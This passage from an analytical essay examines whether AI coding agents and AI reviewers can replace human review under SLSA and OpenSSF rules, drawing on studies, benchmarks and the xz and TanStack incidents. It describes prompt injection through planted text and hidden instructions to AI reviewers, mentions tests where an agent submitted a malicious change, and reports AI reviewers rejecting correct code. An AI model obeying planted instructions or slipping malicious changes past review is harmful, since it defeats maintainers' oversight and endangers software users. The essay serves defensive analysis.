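Bashi AI's ten-second lapse would have been a problem under Level 3, because a project that merges anything while a rule is off can no longer claim continuous enforcement and has to restart that claim from a later version. Manji could see only the current rules in GitHub's settings, so the study had to reconstruct the earlier ones from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped to write.

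SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent can't be one. The two trusted people required for level 4 can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent submits a change from its own account, two humans must therefore review it, although the developer who gave the agent its task can apparently be one of them. If the agent used that developer's account, the records would show a human author, and only one more person would have to review the change. Teams that follow Manji's advice about separate accounts may find level 4 harder to reach than teams whose agents use developers' accounts.

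The Open Source Security Foundation's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (August 2026 version) requires at least one "non-author human approval" before a merge, but only at its third level, for projects with a large number of regular users. It allows a contributor or collaborator to be "any entity" but defines a maintainer as human. Under the baseline, an agent can therefore write code and hold permissions, but it can't be a maintainer or supply the required approval.

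The baseline does not define who counts as the author of an agent's change. If the developer who wrote the agent's instructions can approve the result, one person controls both the change and its approval. GitHub prevents this for its own coding agent, Copilot. Manji reports that when someone asks Copilot for a change, that person's approval doesn't count towards the required reviews.

| How a change gets merged | OpenSSF baseline, level 3 | SLSA source rules, level 4 |
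|---|---|---|
| One person writes it and another approves it | Allowed | Allowed |
| An agent submits it from its own account and one person approves it | Allowed | Needs a second person |
| An agent submits it and another agent approves it | Not allowed | Only under an exception for a "trusted robot" |
| Dependabot submits it and software merges it unreviewed | Not allowed | Only under the same exception |

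According to SLSA (2025), the community had earlier postponed the requirement for a second person because members could not agree on it. The drafters brought it back as the strongest control against many kinds of malicious change to source code, and placed it at the top level because projects with a single maintainer would struggle to meet it. They also suggested that reviewers focus on security so that they would not have to debate variable names.

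in-toto, which Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, introduced, leaves more to each project. The project's owner writes a layout that lists the steps in making the software and who may perform each one, according to the project's own summary on ecosyste.ms. CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment* adds that the owner signs the layout and developers sign their work. Software can then check that the right keys signed the right steps. A layout could assign coding to an agent and review to a person, but the check would not reveal an agent that was using the reviewer's key.

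### Could an agent be a trusted robot?

SLSA lets a project permanently exempt a trusted robot from rules such as two-person review, and gives Dependabot as an example. An agent with that exemption could merge its own changes at level 4. An earlier working draft defined a trusted robot more broadly, as automation with an authentic identity that a project had authorised to "propose and/or approve changes". The current text limits the robot to "explicitly defined contexts" and adds a requirement that no one be able to influence its identity or codebase alone.

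Read literally, this could include a carefully configured agent. A limit on the agent's scope would define the context. The project could give the agent an account that no single person controls, and require two people to approve any change to the agent's software or instructions. It could also fix the model version, although the company that supplies the model would still control what happened inside it.

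The purpose of level 4, to stop one person from changing the code alone, is harder to satisfy. Nobody at a project can tell Dependabot to write a particular function, but a developer can tell a coding agent to do so. If the agent is exempt from review, that developer can change the project's code alone without touching the agent's codebase. An outsider might do the same by planting instructions where the agent will read them.

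A project could deal with this by controlling what the agent does and reads as strictly as it controls the agent's code. For example, an agent might run once a week, take new translations from a single approved source, and change only the translation files. That agent could reasonably count as a trusted robot, but it would lack most of what distinguishes coding agents from dependency bots.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

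On May 11, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The packages had valid attestations that named the correct repository and release process, but TanStack no longer controlled that process. The attackers had run their own code inside it and used its signing identity (SLSA, 2026).

SLSA has separate levels for building packages, and a build system that met the third would have blocked this route. Such a system keeps builds from affecting one another and puts the signing keys out of their reach. Even a well-isolated system can't detect malicious source code, so SLSA distinguishes evidence of what happened from a policy about whether that was good enough. In TanStack's case, the release runs that published the packages had ended in failure, and a simple policy of alerting on that combination could have detected the attack within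 minutes.

An agent's attestations have the same weakness. If someone misleads an agent with planted text, it will still use its own account, run its usual model and sign its work correctly. The signature would help maintainers find the change later, but it wouldn't keep the change out.

### What attestations could have done at xz

The malicious xz releases had genuine signatures because Jia Tan signed the archives. The signatures correctly showed who had made the releases, but not whether their contents matched the public repository, and the deception depended on that mismatch.

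A build attestation could have filled that gap. An archive built by an independent system from a named version of the repository would not have included Jia Tan's altered build script. Jia Tan could still have published a handmade archive, but Linux distributions could have refused it for lacking the attestation. SLSA also describes rebuilders, independent groups that build the same software so that anyone can compare the results. For xz, the maintainers would first have had to make the build repeatable and account for the files that packaging normally adds.

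These measures would have forced Jia Tan to put the script in the repository, where more people might have seen it. But Jia Tan had permission to do that. The attestations would then have correctly shown that an authorised maintainer merged the change and that a trusted system built the release from it, but not what Jia Tan intended.

Level 4 would also have required a second trusted person, who at xz would have been Lasse Collin. The in-toto specification assumes that no "two colluding (or deceived) developers" will introduce a vulnerability together. At xz, one developer was malicious and had already deceived the other for two years. Two agents running on the same model would also fit this assumption poorly, since one piece of planted text might mislead both.

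## What human review catches, and whether an AI reviewer can replace it

A second reviewer protects a project only by examining the change, and many reviewers barely do. The advocates' fifth premise is that the human review a project would give up adds too little to justify the time and effort it takes, so it should be judged against review as busy people practise it. Judged that way, the premise is plausible for routine changes, but not for changes where a missed fault could do serious harm. Besides finding faults, reviewers judge whether a change belongs in the project and take responsibility for accepting it. An AI reviewer can help with that judgement but can't take responsibility for the decision.

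### How people review agents' changes

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) sorts pull requests from popular GitHub repositories into three groups: those opened by an agent's own account, those a person opened with an agent's help, and those with no sign of an agent. Among the changes people made with an agent, 67.5% came from contributors who had written none of the project's existing code, somewhat more than the 61.0% among changes without an agent.

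The amount of review differed far more. No other person commented on or reviewed 79% of the merged changes that people made with an agent, compared with about 20% of those made without an agent. Newcomers using agents got the least attention. Their merged changes averaged 0.15 reviews and took about four hours to merge, while those from newcomers without agents averaged 5.5 reviews and took nearly four days.

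Gao and colleagues suspect this is because people give agents the easy tasks, but they did not investigate the cause. They also did not link usernames belonging to the same person, so some of these newcomers may have been established developers who could merge their own work.

Only 1.3% of the pull requests that agents opened from their own accounts closed without a comment or review from a person. One likely reason is that the developer who gave the agent its task counts as a second person on these pull requests. If the same developer opened the pull request under their own name, their reading of the code would not be recorded as a review.

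*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI, and people visibly took part in 15.9%. In repositories that had both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' and 30.8% of people's, which suggests that projects were not neglecting agents' work in particular. The comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% on people's changes.

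Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public activity, has published figures from two smaller samples. In *Coding Agents* (2026), 44.3% of 230 merged agent changes from May and early June had no human reviewer other than the author. In *Autonomy* (2026), the share was 54.5% of 268 changes from mid-July to mid-August. The rise is weak evidence that review is declining, because each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points and the later sample seems to include an agent that was missing from the earlier one. Amplifying takes a low review rate to mean that agents merge their own changes, but the person who merged a change may have read it first, especially if the agent was working under that person's account.

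### What reviewers say they require

Reviewers describe themselves as much stricter than these records suggest. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, and 65% said they initially trust an agent's pull request less than a person's. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 44% would block an agent's change until someone settled the question, compared with 19% for a person's. Once tests covered the risky behaviour, 41% most often approved a person's change, but only 24% did so for an agent's, and most wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves.

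These answers are self-reported, and some invitations went to developers who had already left review comments, so the respondents may be more careful than average. The survey and the records can also both be accurate if reviewers are strict with the changes they examine but examine few of them.

A second paper on the same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reports that 78% of respondents had more pull requests to review since agents became common in their projects. Respondents also indicated which changes they would probably accept without further explanation if the automated tests passed.

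| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 80% | 62% |
| Refactoring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52% | 20% |
| Login and security code | 8% | 5% |

The survey probably overstates the gaps somewhat, because it always asked about AI second and in slightly different words. Most of the reviewers surveyed would still accept an agent's documentation and tests fairly readily, which supports Bob's view that human review adds little for those changes. Both ashtom and Vercel would let some refactors merge without human review, but only a fifth of the reviewers would trust an agent's claim that a refactor doesn't change behavior.

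### Monperrus's case against mandatory human review

If reviewers are overloaded and often approve changes they have barely read, a project could stop requiring human review. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest argument for this, in three steps.

1. Agents can do everything review is for, more cheaply and on a larger scale. This includes finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge of the code and keeping a team aware of what is changing.
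2. Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. People can't spot subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve what looks right. The faster agents write, the longer the queue grows and the worse the reviews become.
3. Human review now costs more than it is worth. Developers in large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and the number of defects that only a person would catch keeps shrinking.

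Monperrus concludes that a separate agent should review each change, with people stepping in when that agent's confidence is low or the change is risky enough. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. The proposal is therefore closer to Vercel's system than a reader would expect from the paper's title.

The experience of Vercel and DataFusion suggests that the second step describes a real problem. But a project may not need every change an agent can write overnight, and it can also shorten its queue by accepting fewer changes, as DataFusion did when it capped outsiders' pull requests.

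The first step relies partly on SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairing faults reported by users of real Python projects. By late 2025 the best agents repaired more than 70% of them. A reviewer has a harder task, since nobody has told them that a fault exists. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) turned SWE-bench faults into a test of review by tracing each one back to the pull request that introduced it. The best systems noticed only about a third. One commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some other way. A maintainer who judged it by the quality of its comments would have badly overestimated its ability to find faults. The two tests used different models and aren't directly comparable, but skill at repairing known faults is weak evidence of skill at finding unknown ones.

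### How many faults AI reviewers find

Other studies also found that AI reviewers miss many problems. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) gave 100 AI-generated COBOL programs to four AI judges that companies already used in production. Each judge found about 45% to 63% of the errors. Adding hints from a conventional checking program raised the best result to 74%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that review tools identified about 40% of the problems that human reviewers had raised.

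Newer models do much better. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half. For each bug, the AI reviewers received the pull request that contained it but weren't told there was a bug. A reviewer succeeded if its five most serious findings included that bug.

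Claude Opus 5 found 72% of the bugs, for about $3 and ten minutes per review. Opus 4.6, which had the best result five months earlier, found 48%. Opus 5 caught 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed. The models tested on two large private repositories scored up to 25.5% lower there, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone.

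In the benchmark, people had caught a third of the bugs that Opus 5 missed, so the two together found 82%. People were notably better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs. The benchmark can't show which are better reviewers overall, because Yang and colleagues chose the bugs so that people had caught exactly half.

Whether adding human review is worth the effort depends on how many changes are faulty. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that roughly 40 in every 1,000 merged agent changes needed a fix within a month. If the same share of all agent changes contain a bug, then at the rates in this benchmark an AI reviewer would catch about 29 of the 40, and people would have to review all 1,000 changes to catch four that it missed. The true number of bugs is probably higher, because the study counted only faults that had already survived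 whatever review the projects did. The effort would be worthwhile if the four bugs were security holes, but not if they only made web pages untidy.

This is the best case for premise 5, and it assumes that the project uses a strong AI reviewer and acts on its findings. The 72% does not reflect how hard it is to act on them. Opus 5 reported about six findings per pull request, and the benchmark did not count how many were false alarms. Letting any finding block a merge would block almost every pull request, while letting only the top finding do so would have stopped about 42% of the bugs.

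An AI reviewer can also do harm by rejecting correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often do this, and that more detailed instructions can make it worse. A person can dismiss a mistaken objection, but a coding agent that needs the reviewer's approval may instead rewrite good code until the reviewer accepts it.

### Shared blind spots

A second AI reviewer helps most when it misses different faults from the first. Monperrus suggests running several reviewers, perhaps based on different models, and requiring them all to agree. If each missed 30% of faults and their misses were unrelated, two would miss only 9%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains why this reduction doesn't hold for similar models. If both reviewers tend to miss the same faults, a pair misses nearly as many as one alone.

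Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that found 57% of the bugs in a single review. Three independent reviews at that rate would find 92%, but when an agent combined three actual reviews into one list, the list contained only 61%. Using three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, gave 60%. Some of the shortfall may come from the way the agent combined the lists, and some bugs are hard for every reviewer to find.

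A small experiment gives more support for mixing models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer.

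Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate and when they share a developer or a base design. In one comparison that Song cites, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The same product often writes and reviews a change. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent pull requests that had received an AI review. In 208,145 of them, or 84%, at least one review came from the product that wrote the change. A product may use different models for writing and reviewing, and people may also have reviewed some of these changes. But turning on the reviewer that comes with a coding agent won't necessarily give a project an independent check.

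For security, Monperrus recommends reviewers that specialise in finding vulnerabilities. That is sensible, and so is using conventional tools, since the checker in the COBOL study helped the AI judges find errors they had missed. Human reviewers also share blind spots, particularly if they trained together or worked on the same code for years, but their blind spots tend to differ from those of the model that wrote the change.

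### Reviewers that believe what they read

An AI reviewer reads the author's description of a change, and the description may be wrong. In one task based on Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, Yang and colleagues found that every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. In another task, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

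Running the code would expose some of these mistakes, but the agents spent only about 8% of their steps running code and 75% reading and searching. A project could require its AI reviewer to test whether a change does what its description claims. That would catch some honest mistakes, but not a malicious change that behaves normally until an attacker triggers it.

The misleading descriptions in these cases were accidental, but an attacker could write one deliberately, or hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or variable name. Monperrus accepts that nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection and that human reviewers don't face it, and advises projects to treat it as a serious threat. This is a large concession, because the second check may add nothing during an attack, when the project needs it most.

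Human reviewers also believe false descriptions, as happened with the xz backdoor. But they can become suspicious of the contributor as well as the code. During the AISI tests, an outside developer's warning and a maintainer's refusal stopped an agent's malicious change.

### Approvals from Copilot

GitHub has already made it possible for an AI reviewer to replace a required human one. Since September 2026, every review by Copilot has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. By default, this assessment is only advice. Administrators can turn on an option, still in public preview, to let Copilot's approvals count towards the number the project requires.

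GitHub lets a company keep Copilot's approvals off everywhere or leave the choice to each of its organisations and repositories. A repository's administrators can also list the file paths that Copilot may approve, so they could let it approve documentation and leave the login code to people. If someone adds commits after Copilot approves a change, the approval lapses and Copilot has to review the change again. This stops an author from getting approval for a harmless version and then merging a different one.

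These limits are sensible, but you can't tell from a file path what an edit does. For example, a project that lets Copilot approve changes to its test files would also let it approve the deletion of a test. GitHub's announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot may approve its own pull requests. Allowing that would be odd, because GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change.

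In a repository that requires one approval, this option can let a change merge without human review, although the record will still show that the project met its approval rule. To measure how much human review they have lost, maintainers would need to count Copilot's approvals separately.

### Whether the project wants the change

Correct code can still be unwelcome if it adds a feature the maintainers don't want to support or duplicates something the project already has. When event-stream added a new dependency, the useful question was whether the package needed it.

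An AI reviewer can't answer such questions from the code alone. As *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out, a reviewer with no separate statement of what the code should do checks the code against itself. Given a clear statement, it can compare a bug fix with the original report, or a new feature with an agreed design.

So a person can often make the decision before anyone writes the final code, as Zhang and Sun propose. Projects that auto-merge patch updates go further by making the decision once for thousands of future changes. The same could work for an agent that fills in missing translations or fixes bugs that a maintainer has confirmed. It works less well for an agent that chooses its own tasks, because nobody has yet decided that those tasks are worth doing.

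Monperrus argues similarly that architecture belongs in design documents and dedicated reviews, since people who read individual changes mostly comment on small matters. This suits a company that writes such documents better than a volunteer project whose plans exist mainly in its maintainer's head. Review also spreads some of that knowledge. Agents can explain a change to the team in writing, but Monperrus accepts that a project may lose the informal conversations through which people learn how it works.

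### Who answers for the merge

When a merge goes wrong, someone has to explain the decision to users and arrange a repair, and they may lose other people's trust or their position in the project. An AI reviewer can do some of the practical work, such as tracing the fault and drafting a fix. But it has no standing to lose, and switching it off doesn't give users anyone to hold accountable.

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents wanted evidence, before starting a review, that a known person would maintain the agent's code. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause over an agent's change for 29%, compared with 15% for a person's change. Many respondents said they can ask a human author why code is written a certain way, but the person who submits an agent's code may not know.

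Monperrus acknowledges that an automated approval can leave nobody accountable, but replies that organisations can govern AI review as they govern other automated checks. This is a fair answer for some changes. A maintainer who sets up auto-merge for a dependency bot can reasonably take responsibility for updates without reading each one, because the settings show what the bot may change. A maintainer could also take responsibility for a coding agent's translations, but if the agent may edit anything, agreeing in advance to take responsibility for all its work would mean accepting blame for changes they had no way to foresee.

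Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has accepted responsibility. One of Bashi AI's engineers used agents to draft reviews, and a hurried maintainer can approve a change after reading only its title. A named person who approved carelessly is still easier to question than a model, and has a reason to read more carefully next time. But if a project asks that person to approve 100 agent changes a day, the approval mostly determines who gets blamed for mistakes.
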